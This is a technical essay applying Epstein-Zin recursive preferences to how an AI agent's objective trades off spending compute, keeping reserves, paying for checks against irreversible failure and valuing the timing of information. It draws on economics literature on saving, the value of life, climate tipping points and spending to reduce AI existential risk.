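Researchers still disagree about negative θ, which arises when γ and ψ are both above 1. Many models in finance use such values, including the influential long-run-risk model of Bansal and Yaron. The archive-searching program, with γ = 10 and ψ = 2, would also have a negative θ.

Herdegen and colleagues object to this range because the signs conflict. They use an equivalent version of the aggregator that drops the last term and multiplies the rest by e^(−δt). With γ above 1, V must be negative. But ψ above 1 makes every contribution from use positive, and an endless sum of positive contributions cannot be negative, so there is no solution. Solving the problem up to a finite date and then moving that date further away does produce an answer, but they call it a bubble because its value comes from a future that never arrives.

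In that version, the same steady plan of one unit a year, with γ = 2, ψ = 1.5 and δ = 4%, has a value today of −1. This is the sum of +402.4 from the first fifty years of use and −403.4 from the value left after year fifty. Both numbers grow in magnitude as the cutoff moves later.

Shigeta (2025) replies that the problem disappears after a change of scale that preserves the ranking of plans. The steady plan shows how this could work. Measured as J^(1−1/ψ)/(1−1/ψ), its value equals the ordinary discounted sum of positive contributions, and the contribution of the distant future shrinks toward zero, as it should. As Tai explains, Shigeta then defines value over an endless horizon as the limit of values over finite ones. Dang (2021), in *Infinite horizon stochastic differential utility of Epstein-Zin type*, had already argued that the usual transversality condition selects the wrong solution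 in the parameter range most relevant to data, and proposed a different characterisation.

Shigeta's reply seems persuasive for an AI agent, since a designer cares about which plan ranks highest, not about the sign of V. Researchers are still cautious, though. *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026), for example, limits its analysis to 0 < θ ≤ 1.

A deadline removes much of the difficulty. *Consumption investment optimization with Epstein-Zin utility in incomplete markets* (Xing, 2015) shows that values exist for negative θ when the plan has a last date and the agent assigns a value to what remains then. The archive-searching program has a month, so its designer can use γ = 10 and ψ = 2 if the objective also assigns a value to leftover compute. The designer needs to choose that value carefully because it can outweigh all the use before it, as Herdegen and colleagues point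 out.

### Preferences that change along the way

Bensaid and colleagues criticise the standard approach for fixing the preferences, the horizon and the model of how returns behave at the start. An agent may learn halfway through a task that the deadline has moved or that its forecast of compute prices was wrong. They instead build the criterion forward in time. At each moment, the criterion plus the accumulated contributions from resource use must stay level on average under the best plan and must not rise on average under any other.

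The forward Epstein-Zin class keeps γ and ψ constant but lets the weights on the budget and on present use change as information arrives. Explicit plans have been derived for constant conditions and for a standard model of changing volatility. The drawback is that the designer must specify in advance how the criterion responds to random events, whereas the standard approach derives this response as part of the solution. General results on whether such criteria exist are also lacking. A principal who approves a plan under the forward approach would also have to approve the rule for updating the criterion.

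### An agent that acts in steps

Software acts at separate moments, so an agent would normally use the discrete formula. This formula avoids the trap that affects θ above 1, because it gives present use the weight 1−β whatever the future value is. Borovička and Stachurski's existence test also applies to it. For the budget problem above, as the steps shrink, the test reduces to requiring a positive spending rate. All four settings in the table pass, including the two with negative θ.

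Continuous time gives the designer formulas to check a program against. Bayraktar and Lawless credit Kraft and Seifried with proving that the discrete values approach the continuous ones as the time steps get shorter. The remaining gap depends on how often the agent can act. Suppose the risky holding has equal chances of gaining 28% or losing 12% over a year, which gives a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%. An agent that can adjust the holding once a year should put 82% of its budget in it when γ is 2 and 16% when γ is 10. If it can adjust monthly, with correspondingly smaller gains and losses, the best shares are 76% and 15%, close to the continuous-time answers of 75% and 15%.

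More frequent steps do not help with sudden losses, because the formulas assume that the agent can reduce its risky holding while the value is falling. An agent that loses half its reserve between two steps cannot do this.

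## Does a more risk-averse agent keep a larger reserve?

When the only uncertainty is about what the reserve will be worth, a more risk-averse agent (one with a higher γ) keeps a larger reserve if ψ is below 1 and a smaller one if ψ is above 1. The continuous-time spending rates had the same pattern. The reason is easier to see in the exact rule for an agent that acts in steps.

### The spending rule

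The agent again holds W units, spends c and has R × (W − c) next period. If R is drawn independently each period from the same distribution and the task has no last period, the best attainable value is a fixed multiple of W, written bW, as in continuous time. The certainty equivalent of next period's value is then bM(W − c), where M is the certainty equivalent of R.

Write x for the share of the budget spent, c/W. The Epstein-Zin formula becomes

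b^(1−1/ψ) = (1−β)x^(1−1/ψ) + β(bM(1−x))^(1−1/ψ),

and the agent chooses x to make b as large as possible. At the best x, moving a little use between now and later gains nothing, which requires

(1−β)x^(−1/ψ) = β(bM)^(1−1/ψ) (1−x)^(−1/ψ).

Using this to replace the last term of the first equation gives b^(1−1/ψ) = (1−β)x^(−1/ψ). Substituting that back into the second equation eliminates b and leaves

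x = 1 − β^ψ M^(ψ−1).

*Robust comparative statics for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution* (Flynn, Schmidt and Toda, 2023) solves a more general problem, in which conditions change, the reserve can be held in several ways, and there is a last period.

The rule works only if the share kept, β^ψ M^(ψ−1), is below 1. This is Borovička and Stachurski's existence test applied to the agent's own plan, so a high γ with a low ψ can again leave no solution. The test can also fail when ψ is high. For example, if R is 1.2 or 0.9 with equal chances, γ and ψ are both 2, and β is 0.99, the share kept is 100.8%, and the agent could raise its plan's value without limit by waiting longer to use the resource.

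With β at 0.9, all the settings in the table pass. M is 1.029 when γ is 2 and 0.964 when γ is 10, as in the earlier growth example with the same odds. The last two columns give the average reserve after ten periods for an agent that starts with 100 units.

| ψ | Share spent, γ = 2 | Share spent, γ = 10 | Reserve after ten periods, γ = 2 | Reserve after ten periods, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 84 | 115 |
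| 1 | 10% | 10% | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 21.9% | 26 | 14 |

If a designer sets ψ to 2 and then raises γ to make the agent careful, the agent ends up with about half the reserve after ten periods.

The choice of ψ matters more here than the choice of γ, mostly because of discounting. If M were 1, the agent would use a fraction 1 − β^ψ of its resources, which is 5.1% when ψ is 0.5 and 19% when ψ is 2. The fraction rises with ψ because an agent that is more willing to shift use between periods acts more on its impatience.

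A deadline weakens the effect of γ without reversing it. Write k for β^ψ M^(ψ−1). If n periods remain, including the current one, and the last period's use gets the same kind of discounted weight as the rest, the agent spends a share of

(1−k)/(1−k^n).

With ten periods left, raising γ from 2 to 10 lowers the share from 13.3% to 11.6% when ψ is 0.5, but increases it from 19.9% to 23.9% when ψ is 2. Here k can exceed 1 without causing problems.

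### Why ψ decides the direction

The agent values each unit it keeps as much as M guaranteed units later. Raising γ from 2 to 10 lowers M by about 6%, which has exactly the same effect as a 6% fall in a guaranteed return. This leaves the agent effectively poorer, which is a reason to use less now, but it also reduces the return on waiting, which is a reason to use more now. *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk* (Selden and Wei, 2024) derives the size of each effect in a two-period model. The second is ψ times the first, so they cancel when ψ is 1.

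When ψ is 1, M enters the Epstein-Zin formula only as a factor, M^β, that multiplies the value of every split equally, so it cannot change which split is best.

Flynn and colleagues prove that the same threshold, ψ = 1, applies to many other changes. If doubling the budget doubles the value of the future, then higher risk aversion, lower returns, riskier returns and fewer ways to hold the reserve all reduce present use when ψ is below 1 and increase it when ψ is above 1. Earlier economists found that risk raises saving when γ is above 1, but they used time-additive utility, in which γ is the reciprocal of ψ, so they could not tell that ψ was responsible. The common intuition that a very risk-averse agent saves more comes partly from time-additive utility, which also makes such an agent very reluctant to shift use between periods.

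Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand (2010) suggest in *Comparative Risk Aversion* that a different formula for risk aversion would not avoid the problem. They call one agent more risk-averse than another if the second accepts every increase in risk that the first accepts, which is a stricter definition than a higher γ. They also assume that an agent never prefers a plan that turns out worse whatever happens. Under these conditions, greater risk aversion still lowers saving if the agent would save more at a higher guaranteed return, as the agent here does when ψ is above 1.

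In their explanation, an agent that doesn't know the return R saves an amount between what it would save if it knew R was low and what it would save if it knew R was high. Greater risk aversion moves it toward what it would save if R were low, because this improves the bad outcome at the expense of the good one. With ψ at 2, an agent saves less when R is low, so a more risk-averse agent saves less.

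The agent with high γ and high ψ reduces its risk by using compute before the price can change, because in this problem holding a reserve is the gamble. This caution doesn't help a designer who wants units available for a late repair. For that, the agent's objective must place value on the repair, and nothing in the spending rule represents it.

### A reserve that is partly safe

The effect is smaller if the agent can hold part of its reserve safely. Suppose it can buy prepaid credits that keep their value exactly, and it cannot borrow. With γ at 2, it still puts the whole reserve in the risky holding. With γ at 10, it puts only 23% of the reserve in the risky holding. The credits raise this more risk-averse agent's M from 0.964 to 1.006 and, at ψ = 2, lower its spending from 21.9% to 18.5% of its budget. Out of 100 units, it then keeps 81.5, of which 62 are safe, while the less risk-averse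 agent keeps 83.3, none of it safe.

When such credits are available, M cannot fall below 1 no matter how high γ is, so the agent never spends more than 19%. If ψ is above 1, giving the agent a safe way to hold compute may increase the reserve more than any choice of γ.

An increase in the risk itself can still reduce safe holdings. Selden and Wei give an example with ψ at about 3.3, γ at 8 and a starting budget of 10. A unit in the risky asset returns 9.7 or 0.3 with equal probability, and a unit in the safe asset returns 1. The consumer uses 4.92 units now and puts 0.19 in the risky asset and 4.88 in the safe one. If the risky asset becomes slightly riskier, the consumer shifts some savings to the safe asset but reduces total savings by more, so safe holdings fall.

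### When the later budget has an uncertain addition

So far, the uncertainty has multiplied the reserve, as a change in the price of compute would. Other uncertainty adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the reserve. For example, a principal might top up the budget, or a repair might use 20 units.

Keeping more compute in reserve exposes more of it to a price change. But a larger reserve is a buffer against a fixed loss, because a loss of 20 units is a smaller proportion of it. Economists call the extra saving that uncertainty about such a loss causes precautionary saving.

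Kimball and Weil (2003), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, analyse it for two periods with a safe return on savings. They ask how many extra units next period would bring the marginal value of saving back to what it would be without the risk. For a small risk with variance σ² around an average use of m units, the answer is about

γ(1+ψ)σ²/(2m).

The amount that would compensate the agent for bearing the risk is γσ²/(2m). The motive to save is therefore 1 + ψ times as strong as the dislike of the risk, and it is positive for every setting. Raising ψ strengthens the motive. When the risk is small, raising γ also strengthens it, whatever the value of ψ.

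Separating the two parameters makes a large difference to the size of this motive. The factor γ(1+ψ) is 2.1 when γ = 2 and ψ = 1/18, and 27 when γ = 18 and ψ = 0.5. Two economists who favored these values but had to use time-additive utility, which requires ψ = 1/γ, might compromise on γ = 6, which gives a factor of 7.

The answer is less simple for larger risks. Suppose an agent has 100 units to use over two periods, with no discounting, and unused units carry over in full. At the start of the second period, its principal will add either 40 units or none, with equal chances. If the addition were certain to be 20, the agent would use 60 units in each period, keeping 40 in reserve after the first. The table shows how many units it keeps when the addition is uncertain.

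| ψ | γ = 2 | γ = 10 | γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 49.0 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 47.7 | 51.8 | 50.4 |

Raising γ from 2 to 10 now enlarges the reserve in every row, including the one with ψ = 2, but raising it further to 50 shrinks the reserve in that row. At γ = 10, the agent still gives the better outcome some weight. Keeping a unit also narrows the proportional gap between the two outcomes, so it raises the certainty equivalent by about 1.08 units. At γ = 50, the agent plans almost as if the addition will not come, so keeping a unit raises the certainty equivalent by only about one unit. An agent with ψ = 2 responds to this lower return by using more now.

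Kimball and Weil show that raising γ always strengthens the precautionary motive if ψ is at most 1 or at most 1/γ. For any other values, some risk with two outcomes reverses the effect, and some such risk also makes the motive grow as the budget grows. They considered these values of little practical importance because evidence suggested that people's elasticity is no larger than 1. But the designer of an agent can choose any ψ. The archive-searching program has γ = 10 and ψ = 2, so raising its γ is not guaranteed to strengthen its precautionary motive.

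The Epstein-Zin formula causes this reversal, though not the one for uncertain returns. Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, study recursive preferences that are monotone, meaning roughly that an agent never prefers a plan with worse results in every eventuality. They prove that, with such preferences, more risk aversion always means more saving for agents that live indefinitely and have uncertain income and a known return on savings. The result holds with borrowing limits and when one period's income affects the next, provided that a good period never makes a good next period less likely.

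Many agents will face both kinds of uncertainty. Flynn and colleagues show that the simple dividing line at ψ = 1 returns as the additive part becomes small compared with the reserve. An agent with a single fixed allowance and an uncertain price of compute is close to that case. If an agent instead relies on a small balance and regular, unpredictable top-ups, the additive part is large compared with the reserve, and a moderate increase in γ will usually make the agent keep a larger reserve.

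A third uncertainty is whether the agent will be able to use its reserve at all. A principal might cancel the project halfway, leaving the saved compute worthless. The closest economic research concerns people who may die before spending their savings. *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) finds that risk aversion reduces saving when people value being alive. The same reasoning applies to an agent if early cancellation is the worst outcome for its objective, because using compute sooner makes that outcome less bad. All these cases treat the odds as fixed, but compute used on a check can change the chance of disaster.

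### Finding out which side of 1 an agent is on

A designer who did not set ψ directly, for instance because the agent learned its behaviour in training, could try to infer it by adapting a test that Flynn and colleagues propose for households. The designer would make the future worth less, for example by announcing a higher price of compute next period, and see whether the agent uses more or less now. If the whole later budget comes from the reserve, using more now means that ψ is above 1, and using less means that it is below 1.

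The size of the response gives an estimate of ψ. If the return falls by 10% for one period and later prospects stay the same, the ratio of units spent to units kept rises by about 11% when ψ is 2 and falls by about 5% when ψ is 0.5. The tester doesn't need to estimate γ if they know how much the change reduces the value of a kept unit.

A known top-up can make this test misleading. Suppose an agent with ψ at 0.5 holds 100 units, will certainly receive 50 more next period, and does not discount. At R = 1, it uses 75 now. If R falls to 0.9, it uses 75.7, and a tester who ignored the top-up would conclude that ψ is above 1. The fall in R hurts this agent less than it would hurt one that relied only on its reserve, because only 25 of its 75 units for next period come from savings. In this example, the dividing line is ψ = 1/3 instead of 1.

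Using less after bad news about returns is more informative about ψ than using more. A known top-up can only lower the value of ψ that separates the two responses, so an agent that uses less must have a ψ below 1 whether or not it expects a top-up. If top-ups are uncertain, the tester also has to assume that the news raises the need for a buffer no more than it lowers the value of saving.

Flynn and colleagues warn that the test fails if people don't notice the change or find it costly to adjust. They suggest asking people whether they know about the change, or using changes too large to ignore. Tests of language-model agents may need both precautions, because the models in *BAGEN* often misjudged what they would need. An agent that doesn't change its spending after a price announcement might have a ψ of 1, or it might have ignored the price.

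## What happens when a failure cannot be undone?

A check before an irreversible step uses compute to lower the chance of a permanent failure, such as deleting the only copy of a database. To calculate what the check is worth with the Epstein-Zin formula, we have to assign a value to the failure itself. Zero, the seemingly obvious choice, doesn't work for most settings of γ that economists use.

### Why failure cannot be worth zero

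Write p for the chance of permanent failure next period, S for the value of the plan if the agent avoids failure, and D for its value if the agent fails. Both are in units of use per period, as V is. The certainty equivalent is

CE = ((1−p)S^(1−γ) + pD^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

If γ is above 1, the term D^(1−γ) grows without limit as D approaches zero, and the certainty equivalent falls to zero however small p is. The same happens when γ is 1, because the certainty equivalent is then S^(1−p) × D^p. When D is zero, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is as bad as certain failure, so the agent gains nothing by making failure less likely unless it can rule it out.

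If ψ is 1 or less, every plan with any chance of failure is worth zero today, so the formula cannot rank them. If ψ is above 1, present use still counts toward a plan's value but the future does not. The archive-searching program, with γ = 10 and ψ = 2, would therefore use as much of its budget as it could in the first period.

When γ is below 1, a small chance of zero value does not reduce the certainty equivalent to zero. A 1% chance lowers it by about 2% when γ is 0.5. The reduction grows steeply as γ approaches 1, reaching 10% when γ is 0.9 and 63% when it is 0.99.

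### The value assigned to failure

A designer who wants a γ above 1 has to give failure a positive value, and that value largely determines how much the agent would give up to make failure less likely. The table assumes success is worth 100 and the chance of failure is 1%. The last two columns show how much of the success value the agent would give up to halve that chance.

| Value of failure | Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 | Certainty equivalent, γ = 10 | Given up to halve the risk, γ = 2 | Given up to halve the risk, γ = 10 |
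|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.0 | 81.8 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 91.7 | 16.7 | 4% | 82% |
| 1 | 50.3 | 1.7 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 83% | 99.8% |

Few people could say whether losing a database leaves a project with 1% or 0.1% of its value. At γ = 2, the agent would give up a third of the success value to avoid the risk if the figure is 1%, and five-sixths if it is 0.1%.

With a higher γ, the choice of D matters even for much milder failures. When the chance of failure is 1% and γ is 2, the failure term in the formula equals the success term if success is worth 99 times as much as failure. When γ is 10, the two terms are equal if success is worth only 1.67 times as much. When γ is 0.5, raising the value of failure from 0 to 10 raises the certainty equivalent only from 98.0 to 98.6.

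### Deciding whether to run a check

The earlier check uses 5 units and cuts the chance of a wrong deletion from 4% to 1%. If the agent takes those units from the reserve, success is worth 95 instead of 100. The agent then runs the check only if failure is worth less than a threshold, which is 2.7 for γ = 0.5, about 37 for γ = 2, and about 72 for γ = 10. An agent indifferent to risk never runs it. ψ has no effect, because the smaller reserve and the lower chance of failure both affect the future.

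These thresholds assume that the resources used for the check don't make failure any worse. But suppose that a failure would leave the agent with 20 units, or 15 if it has run the check. At γ = 2, the check still raises the certainty equivalent, from 86.2 to 90.2. At γ = 10, the check lowers the certainty equivalent from 28.6 to 25.0, so the more risk-averse agent skips it. The check makes failure less likely but slightly worse, and an agent with a very high γ cares mostly about how bad the worst case is. Raising γ therefore doesn't reliably make an agent check its work.

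### How economists put a value on death

Health economists face the same problem, with death as the permanent failure. Their usual measure is the value of a statistical life, the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 1,000 people would pay $4,500 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying, the value is $4.5 million.

Under time-additive utility, the difference in utility between life and death doesn't affect saving or investment when people cannot change their risk of dying, so researchers who study only those choices can ignore it. But Bommier and colleagues point out that under Epstein-Zin preferences, the value assigned to death affects other choices even when the risk is fixed. They found that economists had handled this value in two incompatible ways.

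Finance researchers usually set γ above 1 and leave death out of the average, which keeps the formula simple. This treats the death term, D^(1−γ), as zero, which is correct only if D is infinite, so they implicitly assume that death is better than any life. With γ = 2 and success worth 100, leaving out a 1% chance of failure gives a certainty equivalent of 101, and leaving out a 10% chance gives 111. An agent with this objective would give up resources to make failure more likely. A programmer could easily make the same mistake by recording failed runs as zero on the scale V^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Every successful outcome is negative on that scale when γ is above 1, so the failed runs would get the best possible score.

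Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, instead gave death a value of zero and set both γ and ψ below 1. They wanted to avoid a result of time-additive models, in which life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a minimum amount. One earlier estimate put that minimum at just under a dollar a day, which implied that over a billion people did not value their lives. Yet studies of Indian manufacturing workers who earned about $778 a year estimated the value of a statistical life at around $1 million.

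With ψ at 0.8, Córdoba and Ripoll needed a γ of 0.57 to match a US value of life of $4.5 million. A γ of 0.74 corresponds to $9 million, and 0.85 to about $36 million. The implied value of life rises steeply as γ approaches 1, and so does the loss from a 1% chance of zero.

Bommier and colleagues object that this combination produces very strange saving. In a two-period problem without discounting, an agent with probability π of reaching the second period keeps a share of

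1/(1 + π^((1−ψ)/(1−γ))).

If γ and ψ are both 0.5, an agent with 100 units and a 10% chance that its project continues keeps 91 of them. Keeping 50 would be better in either case. If the project ended, the agent would have used more before the end, and if it continued, the agent would use the same amount before and after. The agent keeps so much because a low ψ makes it try to raise the certainty equivalent of the future to the level of present use, which takes a very large reserve when the chance of continuing is small. Over many periods with realistic death rates, the formula typically has only one solution, which gives every plan a value of zero. The published version of the model, *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017), offsets the excess saving with a separate term for health. Bommier and colleagues reply that this works only if better health makes people worse off.

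They also show that Epstein-Zin preferences can lead an agent to spend the wrong amount on survival. Unless γ = 1/ψ or ψ = 1, the agent can choose one level of spending even when another would be better in every possible state of the world. Suppose γ is 0.75, ψ is 2 and failure is worth zero. An agent can use 100 units now and, if it survives, 100 next period. Running a check takes 20 of the present units. It raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95% if the database is sound, and from 10% to 30% if it is fragile. The table gives the value of the plan, without discounting.

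| What the agent knows | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The database is sound | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| The database is fragile | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| Either is equally likely | 39.1 | 41.3 |

The agent would skip the check if it knew the database's condition, whatever it was, but it spends resources on the check when it doesn't know. A principal reviewing this decision would find it hard to defend.

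Bommier and colleagues' own remedy is a different recursive formula, known as risk-sensitive preferences:

U_t = (1−β)u(c_t) − (β/k) log E_t[e^(−kU_{t+1})],

where U is the value of the plan and k sets risk aversion. Failure can safely be worth zero here. If success is worth 1 and k is 5, a 1% chance of failure lowers the certainty equivalent to 0.82 instead of to nothing. Adding the same constant to the utility of success and failure changes no decision, so zero is only a reference point. What matters is the gap between the two, which Bommier and colleagues chose to match estimates of the value of a statistical life. The designer of an agent would still have to choose that gap.

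### Irreversible damage in climate models

Climate economists have used Epstein-Zin preferences to study how much to pay now to lower the chance of lasting damage. They usually report the social cost of carbon, which is the economic loss from emitting one more ton. A higher social cost justifies more effort to cut emissions.

*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) models a tipping point, an irreversible change in the climate. In its main case, each degree of warming above a threshold adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance of tipping. After tipping, damage builds up over an average of 50 years to a permanent loss that averages 5% of output. With γ at 10 and ψ at 1.5, adding this risk raised the social cost of carbon in 2005 from $94 to $188 per ton, although the chance of tipping before 2150 was only about one in four under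 the best policy.

The table shows results for different values of both parameters. It compares a version with uncertain economic growth and no tipping point with two versions with a tipping point and no growth risk. In the severe version, tipping is also more likely for a given amount of warming, and the size of the loss is uncertain.

| Source of risk | ψ | Cost per ton, γ = 2 | Cost per ton, γ = 10 |
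|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain growth | 0.5 | $39 | $60 |
| Uncertain growth | 2 | $99 | $62 |
| Mild tipping, 2.5% average loss | 0.5 | $61 | $61 |
| Mild tipping, 2.5% average loss | 2 | $160 | $164 |
| Severe tipping, 10% average loss | 0.5 | $94 | $144 |
| Severe tipping, 10% average loss | 2 | $429 | $498 |

With uncertain growth, raising γ increases effort when ψ is low and reduces it when ψ is high, much as it does for an agent's reserve, with the switch at a ψ between 0.7 and 0.9. With a tipping point, raising γ from 2 to 10 never reduces effort in the reported cases, because cutting emissions lowers the chance of the bad outcome. The increase is negligible when the loss is small and reaches about 50% when it is large. A γ of 10 doesn't dominate the result because even the severe version leaves most of the economy intact, which corresponds to a failure value of about 90 in the earlier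 table, rather than 10 or 0.1.

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, compare Epstein-Zin preferences with time-additive utility in a climate model with seven dates between 2015 and 2400. At each date except the last, society chooses how much to cut emissions, and it gradually learns how fragile the climate is. Passing a tipping point lowers consumption in every later period. Under time-additive utility, raising γ reduces the best early carbon price to almost nothing, because a high γ forces ψ to be low, and a society with a low ψ won't give up much for descendants who will be richer. When ψ is set separately, a higher γ raises the price.

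In Daniel and colleagues' main case, with γ at 7 and ψ at 0.9, the carbon price starts high and later declines as uncertainty is resolved and cutting emissions gets cheaper. Doing nothing for the first five years is as bad as losing 11% of consumption in each of those years, and a ten-year delay is as bad as losing 23% a year. They caution that the early price depends heavily on their assumptions about catastrophe, including a 6°C threshold that they concede may be arbitrary.

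Hogan and Wagner (2020), in *Carbon Prices, Preferences, and the Timing of Uncertainty*, are more sceptical about the benefit of a separate γ, though Wagner worked on both papers. They added Epstein-Zin preferences to a standard climate model, with a small chance that the planet is extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. With γ at 1.45, raising ψ from 0.69 to 1.5 increased the 2015 price from $30 to $137 per ton of carbon dioxide. Then raising γ from 1.45 to 6 increased it only to $148. When they also accounted for extreme warming taking centuries, the same change in γ moved the price from $114 to $115. They conclude that separating γ from ψ turns an argument about the discount rate into one about ψ, and that choosing ψ is partly an ethical decision.

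Their result doesn't show that γ is unimportant for irreversible failures in general. Their model has no tipping point, and its worst damage comes so late that discounting removes most of its weight. If an agent deletes a database at its next step, the damage comes too soon for discounting to reduce it much.

The large effect of ψ also comes partly from economic growth, which an agent with a fixed budget may not have. Suppose an agent with γ = 2 has 100 units to use now, faces one later period, and does not discount it. The agent can give up some units now for a check that cuts the chance of failure from 4% to 1%, and failure would leave it a tenth as many units next period as success. If success means 100 units next period, the agent would give up to 19 units for the check when ψ is 2 and up to 21 when ψ is 0.5. If success means 300 units, it would give up to 32 when ψ is 2 but only 8 when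 ψ is 0.5. A low ψ therefore makes an agent neglect a future failure mainly when it expects to have much more to use later.

### Spending against extinction from AI

The economist Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses time-additive utility, so it doesn't separate γ from ψ. A society chooses how much of its income to spend on lowering a one-time chance of extinction. Extinction is worth zero, and utility while alive is

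u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ),

where θ does the job of γ and equals 2. The constant ū is essential. Without it, utility would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, and extinction would be better than living. Jones sets the value of surviving from the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies use, equal to roughly 180 years of average consumption.

In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy spends 15.8% of GDP a year and lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving either the value of a life or the initial risk reduces the spending to 8.3%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best policy spent an average of 8.1% of GDP a year. These figures ignore future generations.

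In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. Jones derives a test for this that multiplies three numbers: the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what society would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. It is about 3 in the main case, but would be 0.6 if spending were five times less effective. Similarly, an agent's check may not be worth running if it barely reduces the chance of failure, even when that failure would be catastrophic.

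Jones (2024) asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting if AI raised growth to 10% a year. Fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered ordinary death rates, because the benefits would then include lives saved, and the high value of life would count both for and against taking the risk.

Jones needs only one number for the badness of extinction because time-additive utility gives each percentage point of risk the same weight. An Epstein-Zin version would need both γ, the agent's risk aversion, and D, the value of failure, and evidence about small risks is not enough to determine both. Suppose success is worth 100. To remove a 0.1% chance of failure, an agent with γ = 2 and D = 10 would give up about 0.9% of that value, and so would an agent with γ = 10 and D = 61. But if the chance of failure were 50%, the first agent's certainty equivalent would be 18 and the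 second's would be 66.

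## Does the separation bring in a preference about when uncertainty is resolved?

Yes, unless γ equals 1/ψ, an Epstein-Zin agent cares when it learns an outcome, even if the knowledge cannot affect its actions. It prefers to learn early when γ is above 1/ψ and late when γ is below it. A designer who has already chosen γ to suit the risks and ψ to suit the pace of the work cannot set this timing preference separately.

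### A three-date example

Suppose an agent uses 1 unit of compute today, 1 unit at a middle date, and either 4 units or 1 unit at the last date. A fair coin toss decides the last amount, and the agent can do nothing to prepare for it. Let ψ be 1, β be 0.5 and γ be 2. Before the last date, the value of a plan is the square root of the product of present use and the certainty equivalent of what follows. At the last date, the value is the use at that date.

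If the toss happens at the last date, the agent at the middle date still faces a gamble between 4 and 1, which has a certainty equivalent of 1.6. The plan is worth √1.6, or 1.265, at the middle date and √1.265, or 1.125, today.

If the toss happens at the middle date, the plan is worth either √4 = 2 or √1 = 1 from then on. The certainty equivalent of these two values is 1.333, so the plan is worth √1.333, or 1.155, today.

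The amounts and odds are the same in both cases, but the agent would give up about 5% of today's use to have the toss earlier. Spread over all three dates, the sacrifice is 2.6% of use, which is the agent's timing premium.

The order of the two steps in the formula explains the difference. When the news comes early, the agent combines each outcome with the middle date's certain use before it applies γ, so a gamble between 4 and 1 shrinks to one between 2 and 1. When the news comes late, γ applies to the full gamble. The same reasoning proves the general condition, which Lu and colleagues set out for γ and 1/ψ below 1. On the scale z = V^(1−1/ψ), the aggregator adds present use to discounted future value, and risk aversion enters through the averaging of z^k, where k = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ). If γ exceeds 1/ψ, k is below 1 and the agent dislikes gambles over z, more so when they are relatively large.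 Adding a certain amount first makes the gamble relatively smaller, so early news is better. If γ is below 1/ψ, the agent likes gambles over z, so late news is better because it leaves them undiluted.

The table repeats the example for other values of γ.

| γ | Value if the agent learns at the middle date | Value if it learns at the last date | Share of today's use it would give up to learn earlier |
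|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.207 | 1.225 | −2.9% |
| 1 | 1.189 | 1.189 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.125 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 1.101 | 1.058 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.039 | 1.019 | 3.8% |

The premium falls again at high γ because a very risk-averse agent values the plan at little more than its worst case, which is 1 unit at every date regardless of when the toss happens.

### News the agent can use

Information often has practical value, and any sensible objective should make an agent willing to give up resources for it. Suppose the agent in the example instead holds 2 units at the middle date and can carry unused units forward, but cannot borrow. Its principal will add either 3 units or none at the last date, with equal chances. If the agent knows that the 3 units are coming, it uses both of its own at the middle date. If it knows that none are coming, it uses one and saves the other.

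A time-additive agent with γ and ψ both equal to 1 would use 1.25 units if it had to choose before the uncertainty was resolved. It would give up 7.5% of today's use to learn the outcome before choosing, but only because it could then plan better, so it would give up nothing for news it couldn't use.

With γ at 2 and ψ still at 1, the agent would give up 10.7% for the forecast. It would give up 5.5% even if it had to stick to the plan it made without the forecast, so about half of what it gives up brings nothing that its principal could use.

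This matters for an agent that can use compute to make forecasts, such as a simulation of next month's prices. The archive-searching program, with γ = 10 and ψ = 2, would give up about 4% of today's use to get the useless news in the first example. A network monitor with γ = 2 and ψ = 0.1 would instead give up 2% of today's use to keep the outcome hidden until the last date, and would turn down a forecast that required no resources if its practical benefit was smaller than that.

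Ordinary actions can also resolve uncertainty earlier. Lu and colleagues note that replacing a bus engine settles the uncertainty about engine failure sooner than keeping the old one. Their estimates suggest that Harold Zuercher preferred to learn late. An agent that prefers early resolution might run a test migration of a database partly to settle an open question, even if the answer would not change its next step.

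A designer could correct for the timing premium when the agent considers a forecast. The agent would calculate the plan's value with the forecast, subtract its value if the same news arrived but the plan could not change, and spend no more on the forecast than that difference is worth. But this rule overrides the objective, so the agent would no longer always choose the plan with the highest value. A tester could check whether a trained agent has a timing premium at all by offering it news that comes too late to act on, in exchange for a small amount of resources.

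### How large the premium can get

The premium is small in the three-date example, but it can be very large when shocks have lasting effects. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) calculates it for Bansal and Yaron's long-run-risk model. There, the premium is the share of present and all later consumption a person would give up to learn their whole future consumption next month, without being able to change it.

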